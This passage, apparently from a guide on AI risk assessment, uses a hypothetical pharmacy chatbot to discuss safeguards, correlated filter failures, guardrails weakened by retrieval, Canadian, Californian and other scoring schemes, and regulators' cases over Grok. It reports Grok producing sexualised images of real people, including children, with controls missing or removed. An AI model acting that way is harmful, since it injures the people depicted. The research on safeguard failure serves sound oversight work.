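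The calculation also assumes that 1 unsafe answer in 20 still leads to medical care. That proportion might rise, because a wrong dose with a reference to an approved leaflet looks more trustworthy, and fewer customers may check it. If it rose to 1 in 10, the 2.2 cases would become 4.3.

### Why safeguards fail together

Engineers in most dangerous industries use several protections so that people stay safe when one fails, a principle called defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes the usual picture of it, the Swiss cheese model, in which each protection is a slice with holes and an accident happens only when the holes line up.

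How often the layers' failures coincide is an empirical question, though designers sometimes assume the answer. *CivicShield* (2026), a proposal for protecting government chatbots with seven layers, multiplies the layers' failure probabilities on the grounds that the layers are independently designed. But independently designed layers can still fail together, because an input that is hard for one layer to handle may be hard for the others too.

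*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) tested whether safeguards that block dangerous actions by AI agents (programs that carry out tasks) fail independently. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of the actions they should have blocked. If their misses had been independent, 1.1% of these actions would have gotten past both judges, but 5.2% did (29 of 560), almost five times as many. The misses of a judge and a set of fixed rules were closer to independent.

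The same experiments suggest that how well a control performs alone is a poor guide to how much it adds to other controls. An extra pack of rules cut the rule layer's misses from 13.9% to 11.1% but caught nothing that three judges hadn't already caught. A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 86% of the actions by itself but added nine catches under one of the paper's two definitions of a miss. For the pharmacy, a simple rule that blocks any dose above a fixed maximum might therefore add more than a second AI filter.

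Buying the filter from a different supplier than the model's should help somewhat. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' mistakes overlap more when the models share a developer or a base architecture, but also when the models are more accurate. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of AI judge from different vendors. Its experiments couldn't separate possible causes such as similar training and cases on which human raters also disagree.

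A shared cause also limits what extra layers can achieve. *SAGE* (2026), a framework for safeguards on high-impact generative AI, analyses an event that can disable every layer at once. If that event has probability γ, and the layers otherwise fail independently with miss rates ε₁, ε₂ and so on, then:

chance that every layer misses ≤ γ + (ε₁ × ε₂ × …)

Adding layers reduces the product but does not change γ. Suppose 5% of the pharmacy's baseline errors concern medicines whose leaflets are out of date. The look-up supplies the old dose, and any filter that checks answers against the same leaflet approves it. These errors still cause 1.8 cases a year however many such filters the chain adds. The chain would therefore do better to add a daily check for revised leaflets than a third filter.

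### Testing the filter with the look-up on

One control can also make another work less well. A look-up like the pharmacy's is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether retrieved documents affect AI filters. The researchers collected 6,795 harmful requests and over 54,000 responses from eight language models. Five filter models judged each response twice, once with the request alone and once with five harmless Wikipedia passages added to the request.

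The passages changed the filters' verdicts on 8.4% of responses on average, and on 15% for the worst filter, when they should have made no difference. Of the 150 changes that the researchers checked by hand, 64% turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. When the filters judged requests instead of responses, 10.9% of verdicts changed, and 72% of the changes were for the worse. A single passage was enough to cause most of the effect. Telling the filters to reason harder, or to expect retrieved documents, helped only slightly.

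The pharmacy can't just subtract 8.4% from its own filter's performance, because She et al. used harmful requests and general-purpose filters, none newer than 2025, whereas the pharmacy's filter is supposed to use the leaflet. Still, testing the filter alone would clearly be inadequate. A good result in checking requests is also weak evidence about checking responses, because the second most stable filter for requests was the least stable for responses.

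The share of unsafe answers that a filter catches also doesn't count the safe answers it blocks. She and colleagues found that verdicts changed for harmless requests too, so extra documents could lead to wrongful refusals as well as missed dangers. Even a low rate of wrongful refusals matters when most answers are safe. With the look-up on, the pharmacy's chatbot would give 12 unsafe dosing answers a month out of 2,000. If the filter blocks 70% of those and 2% of the safe ones, it would stop about 8 unsafe answers and 40 safe ones, so five out of six refused customers would have received a correct dose. Some would ring a pharmacist, but others would guess, and any resulting injuries reduce the filter's net benefit. The log should therefore record the share of safe answers blocked as well as the share of unsafe ones.

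For crisis routing, the team has to follow the customer further. An estimated 150 conversations a month would show signs of suicidal planning. Suppose the software recognises 80% of them, 60% of those customers accept a transfer, and staff answer 90% of the transfers:

150 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9 = about 65 customers who reach a person

That is 43%, although a test of recognition alone would give 80%. OpenAI's reported 65–80% reduction in unsatisfactory responses has the same limitation, because it measures ChatGPT's responses, not what happened to users.

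### Canada's points system

Canada's federal government gives credit for controls through a points system, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. It applies to automated administrative decisions, such as whether someone qualifies for a benefit, so it wouldn't cover the pharmacy's chatbot or chatbots in general. It does cover some assistants that support officials. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *GC HR and Pay* (2026) describes one that finds approved pay policies and summarises them for pay advisers, much as the pharmacy's look-up finds leaflets.

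In the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a department answers 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77.

| Area | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Risk: project | 22 |
| Risk: system | 17 |
| Risk: algorithm | 15 |
| Risk: decision | 8 |
| Risk: impact | 52 |
| Risk: data | 55 |
| Mitigation: consultations | 10 |
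| Mitigation: data quality, procedural fairness and privacy | 67 |

The risk points make up the raw score. If the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, it deducts 15% from the raw score; otherwise it deducts nothing. The result, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level: Level I up to 25%, Level II from 26% to 50%, Level III from 51% to 75%, and Level IV above that. Higher levels bring stricter duties, such as more peer review and human involvement, but carrying out those duties doesn't lower the level.

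Since 80% of 77 is 61.6, a department needs 62 points. For a project with a raw score of 90, the sixty-second point is the only one that matters:

| Mitigation points | Current score | Share of 169 | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 53% | III |
| 61 | 90 | 53% | III |
| 62 | 76.5 | 45% | II |
| 77 | 76.5 | 45% | II |

Mitigation did not reduce the score in three published assessments, each titled *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*. The one from Employment and Social Development Canada covers a model that sorts old employment-insurance claims. The one from IRCC, the immigration department, covers its tools for routine work-permit applications. The one from the Royal Canadian Mounted Police covers software that groups images of child abuse for investigators.

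Two other projects did get the deduction. One was a trial of automated job interviews, described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*. The other was a prototype assistant for staff who resolve pay problems, described in Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)*.

| System | Raw score | Mitigation points | Current score | Level |
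|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance claims | 30 | 29 | 30 | I |
| Work permits | 52 | 35 | 52 | II |
| Police images | 39 | 16 | 39 | II |
| Job interviews | 33 | 37 | 28 | I |
| Pay assistant | 54 | 37 | 46 | II |

All five seem to have used an earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, with 126 risk points and 46 mitigation points, which put the threshold for the deduction at 37. The work-permit tools missed it by two points and got no deduction, as if the department had done nothing. Both projects that earned the deduction had exactly 37 points. That could be a coincidence, but it would also be expected if teams stopped looking for points once they reached the threshold.

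The deduction changed only one project's level. The job-interview trial's raw score was 26% of the maximum, just inside Level II, and the deduction lowered it to 22%, in Level I. As a result, the trial no longer needed a peer review or a plain-language notice to applicants.

The threshold stops a department from lowering its score with a few token measures. The deduction is also small, so a project can fall by at most one level, and many don't fall at all. Under the current version, for example, a raw score of 110 would go from 65% to 55% and stay in Level III. But a department far below the threshold gets no deduction for adding one more safeguard, while a department just below it can get the full 15% by adding whichever point is easiest to earn.

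The easiest points to earn may have little to do with safety. IRCC earned two points for keeping an audit trail, two for letting staff override the system and one for consulting people outside government. No points depended on how often the tools were wrong. Employment and Social Development Canada reported that its model correctly identified claims with no change in benefits 90% of the time, but only in a comment on economic impact. Kaye (2024) also points out in *AI Governance on the Ground* that the system relies on departments to assess themselves.

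A peer review can correct for some of this. In Global Affairs Canada's *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model*, data scientists from another department aimed to check the immigration department's assessment, judge whether its mitigation was appropriate and identify the residual risk. A project that uses mitigation points to drop to Level I does not require such a review, so nobody outside the project has to check whether the mitigation works.

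### Starting from the worst case

*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) presents BenchRisk, a scoring method that makes the opposite assumption about anything unproven. It rates benchmarks rather than products, based on the risk that someone will draw a wrong conclusion about a model from a benchmark's result. The researchers examined 26 benchmarks and listed 57 ways this could happen, with 196 possible mitigations.

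Every failure starts with a likelihood of 1, which treats it as certain. The likelihood falls only for mitigations that the benchmark's makers have adopted. The researchers checked adoption mainly against public documents. Two mitigations that each halve the likelihood reduce it to 0.25. The scorer then multiplies likelihood by severity. For example, if developers can run a benchmark without limit, they can tune a model to it, a failure with a severity of 0.8. AILuminate restricts such runs, which cuts the likelihood by 70% and the risk from 0.8 to 0.24. WinoGrande, a reasoning benchmark, has no such restriction, so its risk stays at 0.8.

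Each mitigation therefore earns some credit, with no threshold to meet. The two methods also treat missing information differently. A Canadian department that doesn't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, but for risk questions it means that not knowing about a danger lowers the raw score. BenchRisk leaves the likelihood at its maximum when the documents have a gap.

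The reductions are less strict than the starting point. Multiplying them assumes that mitigations work independently. The pharmacy's estimate made the same assumption, and its residual risk could more than double if that assumption was wrong. The sizes of the reductions come from expert judgement, and people disagree even about which mitigations are present. When five reviewers scored the same benchmark separately, they were unanimous on 117 of the 196 mitigations. McGregor and colleagues also plan to let benchmark makers score themselves without supplying evidence, arguing that the makers know details that outsiders can't see. A maker could then lower its risk score just by stating that it had adopted a mitigation.

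## Missing, planned and untested controls

The estimate of 2.2 dosing injuries a year assumes that the look-up and the filter both exist and work as well as the team expects. For most of the time before launch, at least one of those assumptions is false. The team still needs a current residual rating for each hazard, because managers use the log to decide what to build next and whether the launch date is realistic.

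A planned filter stops no unsafe answers until it is built. Once engineers build it, the risk has probably fallen, but the team is less sure how large it is, because the untested filter might stop most unsafe answers or hardly any. The log should therefore record both the residual rating and the team's confidence in it, meaning how far new evidence could plausibly move the rating.

### What the team can credit today

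| State of the control | Pharmacy example | Credit today | Residual rating | Confidence in the rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never designed | Nothing records which staff open stored chats | None | As if the control didn't exist | Unchanged |
| Planned | The filter is due in three months | None | As if the control didn't exist | Unchanged |
| Built but untested | The filter runs, but nobody has measured what it catches | None | As if the control didn't exist | Lower, because the true risk may be well below the rating |
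| Tested on other users or languages | Pharmacists tested the filter only in English | Only for customers who write in English | Higher than with full credit | Lower for everyone else |
| Promised by the supplier | The supplier says it deletes its copies of chats | None until the chain has evidence | As if the control didn't exist | Lower |
| Switched off after launch | Engineers disable the filter because it slows replies | None from that day | Rises to the level without it | Lower if the control also supplied evidence |
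| Unknown | Nobody can say whether staff answer crisis transfers at weekends | None | The highest plausible rating | Low until somebody finds out |

The official rating gives no credit to a filter that is finished but untested. If it did, the team would have less reason to test the filter, because the rating would already include most of the expected improvement. The filter almost certainly catches something, so the best estimate of injuries is somewhere between 2.2 a year and the 7.2 expected with the look-up alone. A team choosing between two projects should use that best estimate. Injuries could still exceed 7.2 a year, because an untested control can also do harm, for instance by deleting a warning and leaving the dose.

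A planned control is easier to rate, but teams are often tempted to count it before it exists because it has a budget and a delivery date. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat partly guards against this by telling departments to complete their assessment at the start of design, when many safeguards are only plans, and again before production, to check that the answers match what they built. The pharmacy could do something similar by keeping a separate forecast in the log: "7.2 cases a year now; 2.2 if the filter catches 70%".

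Controls tested on other people deserve partial credit. Suppose one dosing question in ten arrives in a language in which nobody has tested the filter, and that errors are equally common in every language. The team credits the filter for the other nine:

7.2 × (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 1) = about 2.7 cases a year

The total is only slightly above 2.2, but if the filter doesn't work in the untested languages, customers who use them face more than three times the risk per question that English speakers do. They may also find it harder to check the answer against an English packet. The team should record their risk in a separate row of the log, because the average will make the gap look trivial.

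A supplier's promise is evidence that the supplier accepted an obligation, which helps in a dispute but doesn't show that the control works. A certificate is also weak evidence if it covers a different company. The California Department of Technology's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment* (2025), a form with guidance for state agencies, warns about a vendor that claims to have passed an independent security audit but relies on its hosting provider's certificate. That certificate could show that the data centre is secure without showing what the vendor's own software does with the data.

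Companies switch off working controls because controls have drawbacks. The pharmacy's filter would block about 40 safe answers a month. If engineers disabled it for one month, customers would face more than three times the usual risk during that month. The annual figure makes this look tolerable, because expected injuries for the year would rise only from 2.2 to 2.6. The log should therefore show the current rate, and someone should have to approve the change as they would approve a new release.

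### Why the inherent rating usually stays the same

When a team discovers that a control is missing, it should normally raise only the residual rating and leave the inherent rating unchanged. The pharmacy's baseline has no look-up, filter or crisis routing, so the inherent risk of unsafe dosing advice is 36 cases a year whether or not the filter is ever built. If the team raised both ratings, it would count the same gap twice and make the product look inherently more dangerous than it is.

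The exception is a control that the baseline assumed was present. The pharmacy's baseline includes any filter that the supplier applies to all its customers. Suppose the supplier withdrew a filter that had stopped a third of unsafe dosing answers. The share of unsafe answers would rise from 3% to 4.5%, and the inherent risk from 36 cases a year to 54. The residual risk with both of the chain's controls would rise from 2.2 cases a year to 3.2, if those controls worked as well as before, but neither risk's score would change.

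This exception comes up more often for organisations that use the Australian Government's definition, which assumes that standard controls are in place. An agency might assume that its usual access rules cover a new chatbot, then learn that the chatbot runs on a supplier's system where those rules don't apply. It would have to correct the inherent rating and should check other products it rated on the same assumption.

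### The dosing hazard with one control missing

Without the filter, the look-up still removes 80% of unsafe answers. Without the look-up, the filter still catches 70%:

36 × 0.2 = 7.2 cases a year

36 × 0.3 = 10.8 cases a year

| Controls working | Cases a year | Likelihood × severity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-up and filter | 2.2 | 3 × 4 | 12 |
| Look-up only | 7.2 | 3 × 4 | 12 |
| Filter only | 10.8 | 4 × 4 | 16 |
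| Neither | 36 | 4 × 4 | 16 |

The filter prevents about 5 injuries a year when added to the look-up and about 25 when added to an unprotected chatbot, but the score stays at 12 in the first case and 16 in the second. A manager who wanted to save money and looked only at the scores would cancel the filter, and the number of injuries would more than triple without any change in the rating.

The look-up changes the score only because 7.2 and 10.8 fall on opposite sides of a boundary at 10, and the evidence isn't precise enough to justify scoring them differently. The team's test of the baseline chatbot was consistent with 17 to 67 cases a year. That range implies roughly 3 to 13 cases with the look-up alone and 5 to 20 with the filter alone, so the product could belong at level 3 or level 4 with either control.

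The 10.8 also depends on the filter catching the same share of errors when the look-up is off. It might catch a larger share, because the look-up would no longer have removed the easy errors. But both controls need the leaflets, so if the leaflet database stopped responding, both could fail at once and the total could return to 36 cases a year. A row that listed each control separately as "working" would not show this. The log should say which controls share a component, and the team should rate the loss of that component as well as the loss of each control.

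### When the missing control was the one that found problems

Some controls also produce evidence about the risk they reduce. With the look-up on, the chatbot writes about 12 unsafe dosing answers a month. The filter blocks about 8 of them and records each one, so the team can see which medicines lead to unsafe answers. If the filter stops, all 12 reach customers, but a monthly chart appears to show an improvement because the number of recorded blocks falls to zero.

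The team could fall back on a pharmacist's review of sampled chats. But even if the pharmacist read 300 dosing answers a month and recognised every error, the sample would contain no unsafe answers in about one month in six with the filter off. If the chain cancelled the review too, it would depend on complaints. A customer who died couldn't complain, and a parent whose child recovered might never connect the illness with the chatbot.

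Losing a detecting control therefore affects later ratings as well as the current one. After six months without the filter's records or the review, somebody may propose lowering the likelihood rating because the chain has received no reports of harm. That would be weak evidence, since few reports would have arrived even if harm had occurred. Before counting an absence of incidents in a product's favour, the team should estimate how many incidents it would have heard about if the product were dangerous.

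The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, describes a similar gap in Meta's handling of scam advertising. The Commission provisionally concluded that Meta had not put in place or adapted measures to detect fake accounts that post scam advertisements in bulk, and that its tools for users to report such advertisements were inadequate. Meta had identified the risk, but according to the Commission it had remained largely unchanged over the company's first four annual risk assessments. Meta can still contest these findings. If they are right, the company lacked some of the information it needed to correct its assessments.

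### Ratings that depend on something unknown

For the suicidal customer, the severity is level 5 because the harm could be death. The raters disagree about whether the residual likelihood is level 1 or level 2, so the score is either 5 (medium) or 10 (high). The boundary between the two likelihood levels is one event in ten years. At 150 a month, there would be 18,000 conversations with signs of suicidal planning in that time. The raters therefore disagree about whether the chatbot's response would lead to more or less than one death or permanent disability in 18,000 conversations, which no test before launch could settle.

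The risk score for the stored chats depends on whether the supplier deletes its copies. The team rates the severity at level 4, because exposure of a health condition can do lasting damage to someone's work or family life. The chain and the supplier both hold copies of each chat, and the supplier has agreed to the chain's request to delete its own. If the deletion works, there is one fewer place to take the chats from, so the likelihood is level 2 and the score is 8. If it doesn't work, the likelihood is level 3 and the score is 12. Somebody at the supplier could look up whether the deletion works, unlike the frequency of deaths.

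The Australian Government's rule of choosing the higher rating is for inherent ratings, but the same reasoning applies to residual ratings. The pharmacy would record 10 for the suicidal customer and 12 for the stored chats.

Canada's rule of choosing the lowest-scoring answer is lenient on risk questions but strict on mitigation questions. Under this rule, the pharmacy would record 5 for the suicidal customer, because the likelihood of death is a risk question. The supplier's deletion is a mitigation question, so the pharmacy would give it no credit and record 12.

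The result can therefore depend on how a question is worded. "Does the supplier keep copies of the chats?" is a question about risk, so answering "unknown" would add no risk points. "Has the department confirmed that the supplier deletes its copies?" is about mitigation, so "unknown" would add no mitigation points. The department lacks the same information in both cases, but "unknown" benefits the project only in the first. The Secretariat tells departments to be ready to supply documentary evidence where applicable, which helps to check the answers they give but not the questions they answer with "unknown".

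The Australian rule seems better for product teams because it gives them a reason to find out whether a control works. The chain can lower its score from 12 to 8 by obtaining the supplier's deletion records or paying an auditor to inspect the system. It could also send a chat containing an invented name and later ask the supplier for everything it holds under that name. If the supplier found the chat, that would prove the deletion had failed, but an empty result would be much weaker evidence that it had worked, because the supplier might not have searched its backups.

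The rule is less useful when nobody can resolve the uncertainty. The rating for the suicidal customer case could stay at 10 for years, whatever the team does. If the team applied the rule to dozens of rare hazards, many would score high, and managers would struggle to tell which needed attention. The log should therefore keep both ratings and the reason for the disagreement: "10; one rater said 5; no data on outcomes after a transfer". A manager can then distinguish a hazard that everyone considers high from one rated high only because of uncertainty.

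### California's form and the CORTEX score

Some methods give safeguards their own score. California agencies must complete the Department of Technology's form for all generative AI they buy, renew or develop. The agency's chief information officer first sets the risk level at low, moderate or high, using the highest of the ratings for the system, the data and the business process. A chatbot for residents is an example of moderate risk, but one that handles medical information would be high risk.

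The officer then records separately which safeguards the agency has identified:

| Safeguard level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Not identified | Nobody has reviewed or considered safeguards |
| Partially identified | The agency has recognised some, but must evaluate further |
| Mostly identified | Minor gaps remain |
| Fully identified | The agency has identified and documented all safeguards for implementation |
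| Not applicable | Safeguards are unnecessary or irrelevant |

This scale measures progress in planning. An agency can reach "fully identified" before it has built any safeguards, and testing them later can't raise the level. The pharmacy's team might have chosen "mostly identified" on the day it wrote down its three controls, with the stored chats as the remaining gap, while the chatbot was still running at its baseline risk. The scale is useful for noticing when nobody has thought about safeguards, but a reader could easily take the top level to mean that safeguards are in place.

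For moderate and high risks, the form adds twenty mandatory minimum safeguards, each with boxes for "yes", "no" and "N/A". They include human verification of the system's output, encryption of confidential data, and the ability to continue the service if the AI fails. The agency must meet all of them, so a strong control in one area can't compensate for a missing one in another, as it can in Canada's points system.

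A mandatory list works only if its items fit the product. The pharmacy's chatbot answers immediately, so it would fail the requirement for human verification. It has no login, so it would probably also fail the requirement that the state manage user accounts. A team under pressure could tick "N/A" for both. Some items are hopes rather than safeguards. An agency can promise that the system "will not have the potential to degrade public services", but it can't build or test that.

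Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, propose a scoring method based on more than 1,200 recorded AI incidents. They sort failures into 29 groups and give each a score between 0 and 1. The score is a weighted sum, in which *U* is a figure derived from likelihood and impact:

score = 0.35*U* + 0.15*C* + 0.15*G* + 0.10*T* + 0.10*E* + 0.15*R*

The other terms stand for the social context (*C*), governance (*G*), technical exposure (*T*), the deployment environment (*E*) and the risk left by gaps in the controls (*R*). For *R*, the method suggests these ranges, among others:

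| Gap | Suggested *R* |
|---|---|
| Foundational controls are missing | 0.60–0.70 |
| Nobody owns the risk | 0.60–0.80 |
| Controls are not fully implemented, tested or reviewed | 0.70–0.80 |
| No fallback, logging or contingency plan | 0.70–0.80 |
| Mitigation is inadequate | 0.70–0.85 |

The method does at least show untested controls as a separate number. For a general-purpose chatbot, the default *R* is 0.60, and false outputs score 0.705. If the team learned that its controls were unverified and raised *R* to 0.80, the score would rise by 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03, to 0.735. Losing the filter at the pharmacy more than triples the injuries, but *R* can never change the score by a similar proportion because it is added to the other terms with a small weight.

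The ranges are also strangely ordered, since a product with missing foundational controls can score lower than one whose controls exist but are untested. The default *R* of 0.60 for a chatbot assumes basic controls "without fallback or incident escalation", but under the method's own ranges, a missing fallback should put *R* at 0.70 or more.

Muhammad and colleagues also propose treating *R* as uncertain. In their example, a computer draws *R* 10,000 times from a bell curve centred on 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.05, varies the likelihood too, and reports the middle and upper end of the resulting scores. This is a sensible way to express confidence, but with a weight of 0.15, a shift of one standard deviation in *R* changes the final score by only about 0.0075. The pharmacy would learn more by applying the same technique to its estimate of annual injuries, letting the filter's catch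 rate vary from 0 to 70%.

### Compensating controls

If a control will be late, a team can use a temporary substitute. Suppose the pharmacy's filter isn't ready, so a pharmacist reads every dosing answer before the customer sees it. Reading 2,000 answers a month at two minutes each would take about 67 hours. If the pharmacist recognises two-thirds of the unsafe answers, the estimate is 7.2 × 1/3 = 2.4 cases a year, almost the same as with the filter.

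This compensating control has its own weaknesses. Only about 1 answer in 170 would be unsafe, and people who check long runs of correct answers tend to become less careful. The software has to recognise a dosing question to send it to the pharmacist, and it may miss one like "he's had two spoons already, is one more ok?" A parent with a feverish toddler at night would have to wait until morning unless the chain paid for a night shift. If the chain sent answers unchecked after ten minutes, the control would fail when the pharmacist was busiest.

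A substitute therefore needs its own evidence and must cover the same people in the same circumstances as the missing control. An "always check with a pharmacist" notice covers everyone but may change few people's behaviour. A phone line for customers who took a wrong dose might make injuries less severe but wouldn't prevent the wrong answer. Either could be worth having, but neither justifies the filter's 70%.

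It also helps if the substitute doesn't depend on whatever made the original control uncertain. California's guidance suggests masking or redacting sensitive data before a generative AI tool processes it. If the pharmacy's software removed names and addresses from messages before sending them to the supplier, a failure to delete the stored chats would do less harm. The chain could test this without relying on the supplier. But some customers would still be identifiable from a rare illness or a description of their family, so the team would have to measure how many.

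Temporary substitutes often become permanent because the pressure to build the original control disappears. The log should list an owner and an expiry date for each substitute. After that date, the team rates the hazard as if the substitute were not there. If the pharmacist's review was meant to last a month and has lasted a year, someone should check whether the pharmacist still reads every answer.

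### Grok's image editing on X

In late 2025 and early 2026, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok lacked an effective control against sexualised edits of photographs of real people. Grok operates inside the social network X, where many users asked it to undress women and children. According to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026), Grok generated at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images that users spread on X. Computer Weekly reports that the research group AI Forensics analysed 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok, from the week beginning 25 December 2025. People in "minimal attire" appeared in 53% of the images, and 81% of those people presented as women. Not every such image was illegal or made without consent, so these percentages don't measure the harm directly.

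Grok lacked a restriction that reliably stopped it from sexualising photographs of real people. It is less clear whether X and xAI, Grok's developer, never had such a control or had switched it off. Vergnolle concludes that the guardrails "were removed, or never built", and cites a legal complaint alleging that xAI lacked industry-standard safeguards. The difference could matter when regulators assign blame, because a company that removes a safeguard usually has some reason to know what it was for. Vergnolle also cites reports that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of monthly users.

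X added restrictions in stages, first limiting image editing in public replies to paying users. According to techyes' *X grok sexualized deepfakes eu investigation*, anyone could still generate images through Grok's chat window inside X. The paywall was a compensating control that restricted who could use one route to the harm, but paying users could presumably still make the same requests. It may also have moved some of the activity out of public view, hiding it from researchers who count public posts.

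By 15 January 2026, X had told Britain's online safety regulator that it had measures to stop people using the Grok account to create intimate images. Crowdfund Insider's *Grok Targeted by EU for Possible DSA Transgressions* (2026) describes a plan to block revealing or sexualised images in places where creating them is illegal. Such a block depends on where the user is, so it might not protect a woman in Britain from a user in a country with weaker laws. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that Reuters found Grok was still producing sexualised images of people, even when users said that the subjects had not consented. A team rating the hazard in January should therefore have treated the new measures as built but untested.

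Regulators also asked what X had done before it introduced the feature. Since 12 January, Ofcom (2026), the British regulator, has been investigating, among other things, whether X updated its assessment of the risk from illegal content before making significant changes to the service. On 26 January, the European Commission opened its own case under an EU law that requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It asked whether X had carried out a risk assessment specific to Grok's functions, and sent it to the Commission, before deploying them. Euronews (2026) reports that the Commission had already requested information on how X assesses risks and ordered it to keep documents about Grok.

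Vergnolle examined X's three annual risk reports under the EU law and found that none mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk. In one report, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but judged its controls adequate and rated the risk as low. X may have had in mind controls designed for images that people upload, which could be adequate for those images but not for images that X's own chatbot makes on request. Image editing needed a new row in a hazard log, with its own baseline and "none" or "untested" in the controls column. Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it was either part of X's service or a related system. The Commission has not yet ruled on that.

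Both cases remain open in early December 2026, though Ofcom's has narrowed. According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom decided on 3 February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, and two weeks later it announced an audit in which its researchers would use their own accounts to test X and Grok. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that British law doesn't let Ofcom investigate the standalone Grok service for producing illegal images. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) records that on 14 October the regulator set aside the question of whether X had met its duties to assess and reduce risks specific to children, without making any findings. It is concentrating on illegal content, including child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent. It was still gathering evidence and promised another update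 before the end of the year. If it finds reasonable grounds to believe X broke the law, it will issue a provisional notice, and X can respond before a final decision.

Vergnolle, writing on 3 December, describes the Commission's case as undecided too. Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) reports that the EU accepted corrective measures from X in July, but those concern a separate dispute over a €120 million fine from December 2025 for breaches of transparency rules. If the Commission finds against X over Grok, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, while Ofcom can fine it up to £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

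## Acceptable risk: the standard and who may apply it

The pharmacy's team expects 2.2 dosing injuries a year with the look-up and the filter both working. More testing would make that figure more precise but wouldn't establish whether it is acceptable. The chain needs a standard to decide that, and someone with the authority to apply it.

Whether a risk is acceptable depends on its size, what people get in return, and how easily someone could reduce it. Many patients reasonably accept the large risk of chemotherapy because their disease is worse. A toy that choked one child in ten million would pose a tiny risk, but nobody should tolerate it if the maker could remove the loose part for a penny.

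An organisation sets its risk tolerance in advance, for example at three dosing injuries a year, whereas risk acceptance is one person's decision about one product. If the chain set its tolerance after seeing the team's estimate of 2.2 injuries a year, it would be tempted to choose a number just above that. The person signing could still refuse a risk within the tolerance, for example if a cheap fix would prevent half of the injuries.

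### Four standards for the same 2.2 injuries

The simplest standard is a fixed ceiling. Suppose the chain has set a ceiling of 3 injuries a year. The estimate of 2.2 is below it, but the team's test of the baseline chatbot was consistent with about 1 to 4 injuries a year after accounting for both controls. The chain also has to decide whether the whole plausible range must be below the ceiling or only the best estimate.

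A limit on total injuries also gets harder to meet as the number of customers grows. A limit on the risk to each person avoids this, but it would allow any number of injuries if the product became popular enough.

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), published by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, suggests ceilings of the second kind. A member of the public should face no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year from a hazard imposed on them, and a risk below about 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. If the pharmacy's dosing questions concern 10,000 patients a year, and 1 injury in 500 is fatal, each patient's annual risk of death is about 0.4 in a million. Without the look-up and the filter, it would be about 7 in a million, still far below the upper limit, but 36 people a year would need medical care. A ceiling on the risk of death is therefore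 a poor guide to a hazard that mostly causes non-fatal injuries.

A different standard requires the company to reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the English Court of Appeal held that an employer could omit a precaution only if its cost in money, time or trouble was grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The team would have to list the precautions it hasn't taken and compare each one's cost with its effect:

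- The chatbot could ask who will take the medicine, and how old they are, before giving any dose. If a quarter of the remaining injuries happen because the customer never mentioned a child, this could prevent one injury every two years for a few days' work.
- A pharmacist could read every dosing answer first. At 67 hours a month and a two-thirds detection rate, this would take about 550 hours of work for each injury prevented.
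- The chain could keep a pharmacist on duty day and night so that no answer had to wait. That would take about 6,000 hours for each injury prevented.

The chain clearly has to add the question about age. The night shift might be grossly disproportionate, and whether the chain has to have the answers read during working hours is debatable. By this standard, 2.2 injuries a year is unacceptable today, but a slightly lower number would be acceptable once the chatbot asked about age. A very dangerous product could meet the standard if its maker had run out of practicable improvements, so the Health and Safety Executive combines the standard with an upper limit on risk.

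The international standard ISO 14971 lets makers of medical devices choose their own criteria for acceptable risk. They set these in advance, reduce each risk, and compare what remains with the criteria. If a remaining risk doesn't meet the criteria and they can't practicably reduce it further, they may examine whether the medical benefits of using the device outweigh it. Only benefits to patients' health, their care or public health count, so the pharmacy couldn't include its profits or shorter queues at the counter.

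Suppose the chatbot persuades 15 customers a year to seek urgent care that they would have put off. If the benefits and injuries are about equally serious, helping 15 people seems to outweigh injuring 2.2. But the team would need evidence for the 15 that is as good as its evidence for the filter, and companies usually put unequal effort into testing their products' dangers and benefits. The people helped are also mostly different from the people hurt.

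The fourth standard compares the product with what people would use instead. The chatbot will answer 24,000 dosing questions a year, with about 9 injuries per 100,000 questions. Suppose its customers would otherwise have done the following:

| Alternative | Questions a year | Injuries per 100,000 questions | Injuries a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a pharmacist | 12,000 | 2 | 0.24 |
| Read the packet | 9,600 | 10 | 0.96 |
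| Ask a general-purpose chatbot | 2,400 | 150 | 3.6 |
| Total | 24,000 | | 4.8 |

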